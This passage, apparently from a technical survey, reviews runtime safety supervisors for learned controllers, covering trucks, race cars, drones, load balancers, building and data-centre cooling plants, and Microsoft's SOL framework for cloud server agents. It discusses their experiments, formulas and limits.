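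Chen and colleagues tested the system on a 35-ton truck in TruckSim, a detailed simulator. In normal driving with side gusts, the truck stayed within its limits and the supervisor never intervened. In a harder test, they repeatedly displaced the truck to 0.5 metres from the centre, which is outside the permitted range. The supervisor intervened 3 times, and only mildly. With a carefully tuned linear controller in place of the student, it intervened 11 times and the steering was very jerky. The linear controller had also performed very well in normal driving, so the student's advantage appeared only in the difficult cases. Chen and colleagues give no figures comparing how closely the two controllers followed the lane.

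The experiment does not isolate the effect of training with the barrier, because the student differed from the linear controller both in learning from safe trajectories and in being a neural network. A fairer comparison would train the same network on trajectories computed without the barrier condition.

### Repairing a network after training

The truck's designers planned for the supervisor from the start. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) start with a trained network whose original training data may no longer be available. They run it with a supervisor that looks several steps ahead and replaces any command if it can't find a safe way to continue afterward. The network then learns to imitate the commands actually applied in each state, including the supervisor's corrections, and the process repeats until the supervisor no longer intervenes.

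This simple repair can make the network as cautious as its supervisor. Zhou and colleagues calculate a limit on the performance that interventions can cost. If a run has H steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the extra cost is at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. They conclude that the loss can grow with the square of H when interventions are frequent. But no run can cost more than about H in total. For H = 100 and ε₃ = 0.1, the last term alone is 495, nearly five times the highest possible cost. The formula is therefore informative only when repeated interventions are rare, and it does not show that real losses grow this way.

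The improved method adjusts the safe trajectories before the network learns from them. It brings each command as close as possible to the original network's while keeping the trajectory safe. Both methods were tested in the CARLA driving simulator, on a roundabout with a frictionless patch. The original network had learned to drive at 8 metres per second on ordinary roads.

| Controller on the slippery roundabout | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
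|---|---|---|---|
| Original network alone | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original network with supervisor | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Network after simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Network after improved repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

With the original network, the car skidded out of its lane and did not return. The supervisor brought the car back but slowed it almost to a stop. After the improved repair, the car still slowed sharply when it lost grip, but the network brought it back into its lane without help. This network was also the best of the four at returning to 8 metres per second.

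When the researchers removed the slippery patch, the network with the simple repair still steered inwards at that point and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, because it had learned the supervisor's correction for the patch. The network with the improved repair stayed in its lane.

Repair also matters because this supervisor was slow. It took 0.39 seconds on average to compute a safe continuation, while the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. A simulator can wait for the answer, but a real car at 8 metres per second would travel about 3 metres while waiting. A repaired network needs the calculation less often, but on a real road the result would still come too late whenever it was needed.

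### A race car that trained on the track

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a network directly on a physical F1TENTH car, without a simulator, by using a supervisor to prevent crashes. Learning by trial and error normally involves many crashes, so most researchers train in a simulator and then transfer the network to the car, where it often drives worse.

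Ten times a second, the network proposed a steering angle and the supervisor went through three steps:

1. It simulated where the car would be after the proposed command.
2. It looked up that position and heading in a table of safe states.
3. If the state was not in the table, it replaced the command with one from a simple controller that steers towards the centreline.

To build the table, the group divided the track into squares 2.5 centimetres wide and the possible headings into 41 intervals. A program started with every state on the track and repeatedly deleted those from which no steering command led to another remaining state. The states left at the end are a version of the recoverable region. The table guarantees that each of them has some safe command, but not that steering towards the centreline is safe. The absence of crashes is therefore partly an experimental result.

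Each intervention took one point off the network's score and counted as the end of a training episode, although the car kept driving. The network received no other reward, so the best possible score was zero, for driving without any interventions. This worked because the car's speed was fixed. If the network had also controlled the speed, it could have gotten a perfect score by keeping the car still.

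The network started with random parameters and trained for two laps, or about 800 commands. This took about 10 minutes, including pauses for the computer to update the network. Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the car with one whose network had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. The car trained with the supervisor completed a lap of the training track in 32.5 seconds, while the simulator-trained car took 35.5. It also steered more smoothly and took a shorter path, 61.6 metres instead of 65.7. On a track new to both networks, its path was 17.3 metres long instead of 18.8.

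One network trained on the real car with a penalty for interventions, and the other trained in a simulator with rewards for progress and completing laps. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences, and the better driving may come mainly from training on the real car, which was the purpose of the method.

Tests in which both networks trained in the simulator are more informative about the supervisor. The networks trained with the supervisor needed 6,000 training steps instead of 40,000, and when it was switched off, they completed more laps than the others on all four tracks. On the track modelled on Monaco, they completed 95% of their laps on average, against 70% for the others, but still crashed about once in 20 laps.

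### A load balancer that learns while in service

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a simulated load balancer, a program that distributed incoming requests among ten servers of different speeds. For each request, the learned controller chose a server and how long to wait before sending a copy to another server. Copies help when one server is slow, but under heavy load they can overwhelm all the servers.

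The best choices depend on the traffic, so the controller had to keep learning while in service. Learning requires experiments, and a bad one can create a backlog that the controller never clears. Mao and colleagues compare their supervisor to the training wheels on a child's bicycle. When any server has 100 or more requests waiting, the state counts as unsafe and the fallback takes over. It sends each request to the server with the shortest queue, makes no copies, and stays in charge until all the queues are empty. This works as long as the servers together can handle the incoming requests.

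The controller learns to minimise

Σ Δt · (M + βF)

where Δt is the time between two decisions, M is the number of unfinished requests, and F is 1 while the fallback is in charge and 0 otherwise. The penalty β was 500, so each second under the fallback cost as much as 500 additional requests waiting for a second. Without a penalty, the controller would have learned to cause long queues on purpose. At the start of training its choices are random, and the fallback does better than random choices, so bringing in the fallback would have improved its score.

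The group changed the traffic suddenly three times, once by doubling the number of requests. Each time, the controller's previously learned policy filled the queues and the fallback took over. While the controller adapted, the longest queue stayed below 300 requests and response times below 100 milliseconds. Queues grew well past 100 requests because the supervisor reacts only once a queue has reached its limit. A system that could not tolerate a queue of 300 would need a lower threshold.

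Without the supervisor, the controller made too many copies early in training, response times grew without limit, and the controller could not learn at all. With the supervisor, it still broke the queue limit regularly at this stage, but the fallback cleared the backlog each time, so training could continue. Once it had adapted, the supervised controller had response times 9.8% shorter than those of the best fixed rule on one kind of traffic and 11.5% shorter on another.

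### Whether training removes the performance cost

Mao and colleagues also prove that the best possible controller for the original system remains the best under supervision if it never enters the unsafe region. No controller in their simulation strictly meets this condition, because requests arrive at random and there is always a small chance that hundreds arrive almost at once.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They consider a perfect supervisor, which intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest possible recoverable region. They show that the best controller trained and used with this supervisor performs as well as the best controller that is always safe.

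A perfect supervisor lets every safe command through, so the best safe controller acts just as it would alone. The supervisor corrects any other controller's unsafe commands, so that controller also behaves safely and cannot earn more reward than the best safe one. Training can therefore search for the highest reward and leave safety to the supervisor.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simulated car, with a supervisor in place, to reach a goal or circle quickly inside a walled area. One supervisor simulated the car's future under the fallback and checked that it could come to a stop. With this supervisor, the car broke no safety rule during training, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of networks trained without one. A second supervisor, which relied only on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

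The proof depends on the supervisor being perfect. As in the pendulum example, the safe regions that engineers can compute are often much smaller than the true ones, and a late check shrinks them further. Suppose the small plant's reward is highest at x = 0.95 and the supervisor's edge is at 0.9. The plant could safely stay at 0.95, but no amount of training will get it there. Training can recover the reward lost when a controller keeps pressing against the edge, but not the reward lost because the edge is in the wrong place.

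*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the size of the first drawback. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the space it was allowed to use, so following the path precisely would repeatedly take it to the limits. The supervisor searched for a safe continuation 50 times a second and changed each command as little as possible. The researchers used it in training in three ways: it corrected the drone's commands, the drone lost points in proportion to the square of each correction, and every training flight started from a recoverable state.

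With the supervisor active in the final test, a network trained without it scored 200.2 out of a possible 250. The best network trained with it scored 214.1, about 7% more, and its commands changed much less abruptly. But a network trained without the supervisor and penalized during training for breaking the limits scored 210.3. Most of the gain in score thus came from teaching the network to respect the limits, and a penalty alone was nearly enough for that.

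Flights with a real Crazyflie drone gave a similar result. The average scores were 263.5 for the network trained with neither supervisor nor penalty, 311.7 for the one trained with a plain penalty, and 316.1 for the best one trained with the supervisor. Each network flew only five times, so the difference between the last two scores is weak evidence that either method is better.

The supervisor helped most clearly during training. In the figure-of-eight simulation, networks trained with a plain penalty or no penalty broke the limits in 67% to 83% of training steps, while those trained with the supervisor broke them in about 0.2%. This matters a great deal if training takes place on a real machine. The supervised networks also needed fewer steps to reach a good score, though each step took about five times as long to compute. In a more detailed simulator, where the drone's own software took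 up most of the computing time, each step took only about 13% longer.

The controllers in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the supervisor and the associated penalty reduced the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a four-rotor drone. The supervised controllers could therefore work with fewer updates. Because the experiment removed the supervisor and the penalty together, it does not show which was responsible.

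### What happens when the supervisor is switched off

A network that always trains with a supervisor may come to rely on it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that this risk is always present. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this reliance by testing each network with and without the supervisor.

| How the simulated drone trained | Score with supervisor | Score without supervisor |
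|---|---|---|
| Without supervisor, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Without supervisor, penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| With supervisor, correction penalty of 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With supervisor, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With supervisor, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With supervisor, correction penalty of 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The network with the best supervised score could hardly fly without the supervisor. This happened because, after each correction, the training program stored the command the network had proposed together with the result of the command the supervisor had applied. If the supervisor reduces every command above 0.3 to 0.3, then proposing 5 has the same result as proposing 0.3. Only the penalty for corrections favors the smaller command, and a weak penalty may not be enough to teach the network to propose it.

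This also shows a limit of the proof by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues. The proof needs no penalty because it assumes that the same supervisor stays in place, but under that assumption a network that depends on the supervisor is as good as one that doesn't.

With a penalty of 10, the average score was the same with and without the supervisor, and less than 2% below the best supervised score. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues still recommend leaving the supervisor on, because the unsupervised scores varied much more (a spread of 50 points instead of 14) and every network in the study broke the limits when it flew without the supervisor.

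*CBF-RL* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains a controller to work without a supervisor. During training, a control barrier function corrects the commands and adds a reward term that favours safer behaviour. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs with no supervisor running. Together with the race car, this shows that a controller trained with a supervisor need not depend on it afterwards. But removing the supervisor also removes the guarantee, so safety has to be judged from successful trials, and a supervisor is supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

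A controller's dependence on its supervisor matters even if nobody plans to switch the supervisor off, because a supervisor that reacts late is briefly the same as none. In the SOTER drone simulations, the operating system sometimes failed to run the fallback in time. During such a delay, a controller that has learned to propose extreme commands near the edge of its allowed range would do more damage than one that has learned to avoid the edge. None of these studies tested a controller with a slower supervisor than the one it had trained with, but the drone's scores suggest that the difference could be large.

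It is therefore useful to test any controller trained under supervision in a simulator with the supervisor switched off. The test shows how much the controller relies on being corrected, though it doesn't measure the safety of the complete system. The number of interventions in normal operation is a less direct sign of that reliance, because a rare correction may still be the only thing preventing a crash.

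### Experience near the edge

A supervisor also affects which situations the learned controller practises. If the supervisor steps in early, the controller gets little experience of recovering from trouble near the edge of the allowed range, where good decisions matter most.

The load balancer has a severe form of this problem because its training method can use only the results of the controller's own decisions. It discards everything that happens while the fallback is in charge, so the controller learns that long queues are bad but not how to clear them. Mao and colleagues note that this can waste a substantial part of the data, especially after a change in traffic, and suggest methods that could also learn from the fallback's decisions. The race car's network had a similar gap in its training because each episode ended at the first intervention.

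The truck's training avoided the gap by including recoveries. The example trajectories started up to 0.5 metres from the lane's centre, beyond the permitted 0.3, and in the simulation the student steered the truck back from there without help. A program computed the examples in advance, so no real truck had to leave its lane. Chen and colleagues still warn that the student can perform poorly in conditions its training examples don't cover.

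A controller that learns on a real machine can't practise recovering from states outside the allowed range, because the supervisor has to prevent them. Developers could let it practise recoveries in a simulator first and use the real machine for the rest of its training, although the simulated recoveries would be only as good as the simulator. They could also widen the range gradually as the controller improves, as long as it stays within the recoverable region. The controller would need further training each time, because one that has adapted to a particular range may perform worse in another. If developers replace the learned controller, the supervisor still guarantees safety, but good performance depends on the controller having trained with that supervisor.

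## Cooling plants: ranges set by operators

Researchers chose the limits in the examples so far, but in a working cooling plant the operators have to help choose them, because they know what temperatures and pressures the equipment can withstand and how warm the servers or offices may get.

Large buildings and data centres often use chilled water for cooling. Machines called chillers cool the water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers outside release the heat. Each machine has an ordinary control loop that adjusts it to reach a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature of 45°F (7°C). In most plants, hand-written rules determine the setpoints and which machines run. A learned controller can take over these decisions to save energy, while the ordinary loops continue to run the machines.

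### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a learned system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. Google (2016) reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test. Neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within the operating limits.

According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators learned from the system but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. Google therefore let a newer version control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it goes through these steps:

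1. Software in Google's cloud reads thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards any settings it is not confident about and any that would break a list of limits defined by the operators.
4. It sends the best remaining settings to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

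Both checks are synchronous. The local check can still stop a bad command if the cloud software contains a mistake. A monitor also watches the plant continuously and gradually moves it to a neutral state if the learned controller breaks a limit. Operators can disengage the learned controller at any time, and the plant then returns to its on-site rules.

Gamble and Gao do not publish the limits, but they say they deliberately kept the system in a narrow range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability. Between September 2017 and July 2018, its improvement over the plants' past energy use per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. They attribute the growth to more training data and planned to widen the range later.

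### Two buildings and 83 limits

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems, to adapt the data-centre method to two commercial sites. One was a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling demand varies more at such sites than in a data centre because people come and go.

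The learned controller, BCOOLER, had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on measured outcomes. A command limit might keep a chiller's setpoint between 40 and 52°F, and software can check it exactly. An outcome limit might keep the water in the main supply pipe at or below 45°F, and checking it in advance requires predicting the temperature.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of its 12 settings, all within the command limits. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and the 24 outcomes over the next 15 minutes. For an outcome with an upper limit U, a combination passes if

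m + s ≤ U

where m is the average of the ten predictions and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2. If s is 0.5, the total is 44.7 and the combination passes. If s is 1, the total is 45.2 and it fails. The allowed range is therefore smaller where the networks are less certain. From the combinations that pass, BCOOLER usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it instead tries a promising but less certain one in order to learn.

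The outcome check is only as reliable as the networks' predictions, a weakness that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in guards that use learned perception. The building's conventional management system therefore provides a separate check and can change a command before it reaches the equipment.

The fallback is the plant's existing set of rules. BCOOLER takes control only after an operator flips a switch. It loses control automatically if it breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount or finds no permitted command. Staff at either company can also switch it off. After a manual shutdown, Trane has to flip the switch again before BCOOLER can resume control. This works like the latches in the Simplex systems, except that a person releases it.

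### Limits that were too tight

Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list all such situations in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some chosen by the manager. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted command. The plant then went back to its rule-based control, so these contradictions reduced energy savings but did not make the plant less safe.

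Luo, Paduraru and colleagues found other mistakes by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the rule-based controller took an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Some outcome limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The group worked with Trane to relax the limits by hand, whereas the network-traffic system described later recomputes its ranges automatically. BCOOLER met its outcome limits about as often as the rule-based controller did, but not always.

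One limit, meant to prevent wear, kept a chiller from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the controller would have to predict whether the others could meet demand for that long, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. So the group used a hand-written rule for this decision and left the remaining settings to the networks.

In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main pipe reading to 45°F. A fixed limit of 45°F on the chiller's setpoint would have prevented this energy saving. But the higher setpoint is acceptable only if the main pipe sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is actually at 47°F, and a supervisor that uses the same sensor will not detect the violation.

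### Why a slow plant can wait for the check

BCOOLER has about one minute to choose a command after receiving new measurements. Temperatures in a large building change slowly, so it can wait far longer than a drone could. Suppose a room warms by 0.1°C per minute when its cooling is too weak. A one-second check then adds less than 0.002°C of warming before the correction, and a full minute's delay adds 0.1°C. An asynchronous check would have almost no benefit here, so the designers can check every command before it takes effect.

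The five minutes between commands matter more, because a bad command that both checks miss stays in force until the next decision, and the room could warm by 0.5°C. The allowed range needs a margin for this, or a monitor has to intervene before then, as in Google's data centres. Some quantities change faster than temperature. A change in water flow, for example, takes full effect within about five minutes.

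Data centres that train AI models may tolerate less delay. Phaidra (2026), which sells learned cooling controllers, says in a March 2026 press release that thousands of AI chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers respond only once the coolant warms up, which according to the company delays them by three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller responds to the chips' power use instead, and the company reports response times below ten seconds and 75% to 80% less temperature overshoot. If the company's own figures are right, a one-minute check would cancel most of the benefit of reacting early, and a supervisor that relied on coolant temperature would detect the danger minutes late.

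### The smallest correction that satisfies a limit

BCOOLER can discard bad commands because it has thousands of others to choose from. Many learned controllers produce only one command at a time, so a supervisor has to correct a bad command instead of discarding it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a "safety layer" that makes this correction with a short formula. Data-centre cooling was one of its intended applications.

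For each limited quantity, such as a temperature, the safety layer uses the model

c′ ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the current value, c′ is the value one step later and a is the command. A small neural network computes g, the sensitivity of the quantity to the command, from the current state. If the command consists of several numbers, g has one sensitivity for each, and g·a means multiplying each number by its sensitivity and adding the results.

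Let μ be the learned controller's proposed command and C the upper limit. The corrected command is

a* = μ − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·μ + c − C)/(g·g))

The numerator is how far the predicted value would exceed the limit. If the prediction is within the limit, λ is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the formula gives the closest command for which the prediction exactly meets the limit.

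Suppose a server room is at 26°C and its limit is 27°C. The command is a change in the temperature of the supplied air, and each degree of change warms the room by 0.5°C in one step. The learned controller proposes raising the air temperature by 3°C to save energy, which would bring the room to 27.5°C. The calculation is

λ = (0.5 × 3 + 26 − 27)/0.5² = 2

a* = 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2

The safety layer therefore raises the air temperature by 2°C instead of 3°C, and the predicted room temperature is 27°C. The safety layer needs only a few multiplications. Like the control barrier function on the truck, it corrects the command without switching controllers.

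Dalal and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the others, a spaceship had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena without touching the walls. None of the tasks involved a cooling plant, but the group chose the ball because its motion follows the same kind of equation as heat transfer, and the spaceship because it has inertia, as moving water does.

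The model of the limits was first trained on 1,000 runs of random commands for each task. An ordinary learning program then practised with the safety layer in place. In ten training runs on each task, it never broke a limit during evaluation. Without the layer, many episodes ended in violations, even when the program lost points for approaching a boundary. On the spaceship tasks, only the program with the safety layer learned to reach the target reliably.

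The safety layer started correcting before the real boundary, which left some room for error. For the ball, for example, the real boundaries were at 0 and 1, but the layer's limits were at 0.1 and 0.9. The random runs that supplied the data had no safety layer and stopped whenever they crossed a boundary. Collecting similar data in a real plant would require a fallback that takes over at that point, or logs that already contain varied commands.

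### When the correction fails

The formula is exact only if its model is accurate. If each degree of warmer air actually heats the server room by 0.8°C, the corrected command of 2°C brings the room to 27.6°C, above the limit. Setting the limit in the formula at 26.5°C would reduce the corrected command to 1°C and keep the room at 26.8°C. This margin wastes energy when the model is accurate.

The model can also be wrong because its training data varies too little. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues found that their early networks almost ignored the commands, because the rule-based controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data. A safety layer trained on such data might estimate a sensitivity of 0.05 instead of 0.5. It would then predict 26.15°C for the proposed command and allow it, although the real result would be 27.5°C. To address this, the BCOOLER group tested whether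 the networks responded sensibly to changes in each command, and trained them only on data that BCOOLER itself had produced. Dalal and colleagues also found that varied data mattered more than low prediction error. When they held one random command constant throughout each run, the model's predictions improved but the safety layer worked less well.

Another weakness is that only the command can change the temperature in the model. If the command is zero, the model predicts no change in temperature, even if the servers have just become busier. The model also predicts only one step ahead, so a command can pass the check if it meets the limit now but leaves the plant with too much momentum to meet it later.

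The formula also assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Suppose the learned controller proposes raising the setpoints of two cooling units by 3°C each. One limit caps the first unit's increase at 2°C, and another caps the combined increase at 4.5°C. The value of λ is 1 for the first limit and 0.75 for the second. The safety layer corrects only for the limit with the larger λ, giving increases of 2°C and 3°C, which total 5°C and break the second limit. The closest command that meets both limits raises the setpoints by 2°C and 2.5°C.

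A general optimisation program would find this answer, as would trying every pair of limits. BCOOLER's 24 outcome limits make 276 pairs, which is manageable for a slow plant, but the number of combinations grows quickly if more than two limits can apply together. Dalal and colleagues also suggest training one model for several limits, such as a model of the distance to the nearest wall. They tried this with two limits on their simplest task and left larger groups to future work. If the limits contradict each other, as BCOOLER's sometimes did, none of these methods can find an acceptable command, and the plant needs a fallback.

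### The action governor

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, include a fallback in the rule itself. Their supervisor also looks for the smallest correction, but it considers disturbances and what could happen after the next step. If x is the current state and u₁ the proposed command, it chooses the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u₁‖ subject to f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every w ∈ W

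The command must also respect the limits that apply immediately. The function f predicts the next state, and W contains every disturbance the designers expect. S is a set of safe states from which a backup controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely and will eventually return it to S. If no command solves the problem, the backup controller takes over.

Suppose changes in the servers' activity can warm the server room by up to 0.2°C in one step. If the backup controller can stop the warming immediately, S extends to 27°C and the governor permits a change of 1.6°C in the air temperature. If the room could warm by another 0.3°C before the backup takes effect, S ends at 26.7°C and the governor permits a change of only 1°C. The safety layer would have allowed 2°C in both cases.

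Fang and colleagues prove that if a suitable command exists at the start, the plant stays within its limits from then on. Earlier action governors required a set that the plant would never leave under the backup controller. The generalised version lets the plant leave the set S temporarily, as long as it respects the limits and returns. Sets that allow this can be easier to compute and take less memory. When the model is linear and the plant never leaves the set under the backup controller, a suitable command always exists, and the backup controller is needed only to calculate the set in advance.

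The governor gives a stronger guarantee than the safety layer, but its designers need a reliable model and a limit on every disturbance, while the safety layer can learn its model from logs. In a cooling plant, the governor's guarantee would no longer apply if the servers produced more heat than the designers had allowed for.

### What the energy savings show

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues compared BCOOLER with the rule-based controller by letting them run each plant on alternate days for three months. They ignored the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Trane had improved the rules before the test, so the savings might be larger in an average plant. Both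 tests took place between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, so they provide limited evidence about the rest of the year.

This is better evidence than a comparison with a plant's past performance, which can also reflect changes in weather, equipment or demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) treats the two tests as field experiments rather than proof of a lasting, widespread deployment. Google's 40% figure from 2016 has weaker support. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticised it for a lack of peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

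More recently, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported 14% to 21% less cooling energy in a commercial data centre over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violations. The controller learned from existing records, and its training score fell as temperatures approached or exceeded the limits. This penalty trains the controller to avoid high temperatures, but it does not block commands as a supervisor can.

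*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned controller in a house saved 20.9% of heat-pump energy compared with a constant temperature setting. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6% to 38.3%, so the size of the saving is quite uncertain.

These results show that learned controllers can save energy while working within limits. They do not show how much saving the limits prevented, because no comparison included the same controller without them. In the drone and steering simulations, researchers could let the unsupervised controller crash and calculate how much of its speed the supervisor had preserved. Nobody can reasonably do that with an occupied building or a working data centre. BCOOLER's 9% saving might be nearly all that was possible on the campus, or only half.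 The difference between Google's savings of 40% in 2016 and 30% in 2018 does not measure the savings lost to safety limits either, because the two figures use different measures and baselines.

A plant's operators could estimate how much extra energy the plant uses because of one limit by relaxing that limit on alternate days, provided the wider range is also safe. But if relaxing it saves only 1% or 2%, ordinary variation in weather and demand could hide the effect for months. They could also record the predicted energy use of the best command that the limits ruled out. This would be easier but less reliable, because the controller has little or no data on commands outside the limits.

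## Cloud servers: separate loops for learning and for acting

A building warms up slowly, so BCOOLER can take a minute to choose each command, but on a cloud server, demand for processor time can change within milliseconds. A learned controller on the server also has to share the processors with customers' programs, which have priority. Its predictions may therefore arrive late or describe a workload that has already changed.

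*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for building learned controllers that remain safe under these conditions. Researchers at Microsoft, Stanford University and the University of Texas at Austin designed it for the servers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The name stands for Safe On-node Learning, where a node is a single server. SOL separates learning from acting, so the acting part can return the server to a safe setting even while the learning part is stuck.

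### Agents with little processor time

In cloud computing, an "agent" is a small program that manages one aspect of a server. Wang, Berger and colleagues counted 77 agents on Azure's servers, and all 77 followed fixed rules or the results of earlier analysis. The researchers judged that 27 could benefit from learning: 18 that monitor the server, seven "watchdogs" that look for faults, and two that distribute resources such as power and memory.

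Azure limits what each agent can use, because agents compete with customers for the server's resources. A watchdog might get 1% of the processor time and 200 megabytes of memory. Agents also have lower priority than the customers' programs and the operating system. When the server is busy, an agent may wait for an unpredictable time, even if it needs to respond to that surge in activity.

Moving the learning to a central computer would avoid this competition, but the network is too slow for some decisions. One of SOL's agents, for example, makes predictions for only the next 25 milliseconds. The amount of data is also a problem, because frequent scans of the memory of one 16-gigabyte virtual machine produce about 100 megabytes of measurements a minute.

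Agents have no access to the inside of a customer's virtual machine, so they can't directly measure whether the customer's website has become slow. They have to infer this from outside measurements, such as how long the virtual machine waits for a processor. SOL's allowed operating ranges therefore apply to these indirect measurements, which can miss problems that affect the customer.

### Two loops joined by a queue

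Each SOL agent has a Model, which learns and makes predictions, and an Actuator, which changes the server's settings. They run in separate threads, which the operating system can schedule independently. Developers write the functions for both parts and specify how often they should run, and SOL schedules them.

The Model works in periods called learning epochs. In each epoch it goes through these steps:

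1. It collects measurements and discards any that are invalid.
2. Once it has enough valid ones, it updates what it has learned and makes a prediction.
3. It gives the prediction an expiry time and puts it in a queue for the Actuator.

If the Model doesn't have enough valid measurements when the time allowed for the epoch runs out, it sends a default prediction, which is a cautious choice based on a simple rule. Default predictions also expire, because they depend on recent measurements.

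The Actuator acts as soon as a new prediction arrives. If it has no unexpired prediction after a maximum wait, it takes a safe action, such as setting the processor to its normal speed. This action is SOL's version of a fallback controller. It protects customers but gives up some of the efficiency the learned controller could have gained.

An expiry time prevents the Actuator from acting on an old prediction, but it does not undo an action already taken. If the Actuator has raised the processor's speed, the speed stays high until something changes it. SOL therefore also needs the maximum wait, which limits how long a setting can stay in place without a new decision.

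SOL runs learning and acting in separate loops because learning can take an unpredictable amount of time, and the Actuator has to be able to run without waiting for it. The robot framework ULGEN did almost the opposite, making its timing more reliable by running the check and the controller as one step that nothing could interrupt.

The separation works only if the Actuator gets processor time. Both threads belong to the same program, so if the server gives that program no time, neither can run and the maximum wait passes without a safe action. The Actuator does much less computation than the Model, so it is more likely to run on time, but SOL can't guarantee that it will. In the SOTER drone simulations, similar scheduling delays caused crashes.

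Developers must also supply a clean-up function that stops the agent and restores the server's normal settings. Operators can call it at any time, so it must work whatever state the agent is in, even if the agent has crashed or stopped responding. Calling it twice must do no harm. This lets operators shut down a misbehaving agent without knowing how it works.

### Three checks, from early to late

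SOL requires three kinds of check, which apply at successive stages between the measurements and their effect on customers.

The earliest check tests each measurement before the Model learns from it. At the scale of a cloud platform, some counters will be faulty or wrongly configured, and a learning program will usually keep making predictions from bad data. Developers specify a permitted range for each measurement, or a simple test of how the values are distributed. These tests can't detect a reading that is wrong but plausible.

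Next, the model assessment tests at regular intervals whether the predictions have been accurate enough. If they have not, SOL intercepts new predictions and sends the Actuator default ones. The Model continues to learn meanwhile, so it can recover and regain control without human help.

The outcome check ignores the Model and measures whether the server or its customers are being harmed. If they are, SOL calls a function to limit the damage and pauses the Actuator's normal loop until the problem is gone. This check can catch failures that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't depend on knowing their cause.

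Wang, Berger and colleagues call the outcome check a lagging indicator, meaning it responds only after harm has begun. It usually also has to average measurements over time, since a single bad reading could be chance. The assessment, by contrast, may detect an inaccurate model before the model's decisions do any harm.

The check on measurements is synchronous, because it runs before each measurement reaches the Model. The other two checks are asynchronous, which is acceptable for SOL's agents because a bad decision wastes power or slows a customer's program for a while, and the agent can reverse it.

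### An overclocking agent that gets stuck

Overclocking means running a processor faster than its normal design limit. It speeds up calculations but uses more power and wears out the hardware. It barely speeds up a program that spends most of its time waiting for a disk.

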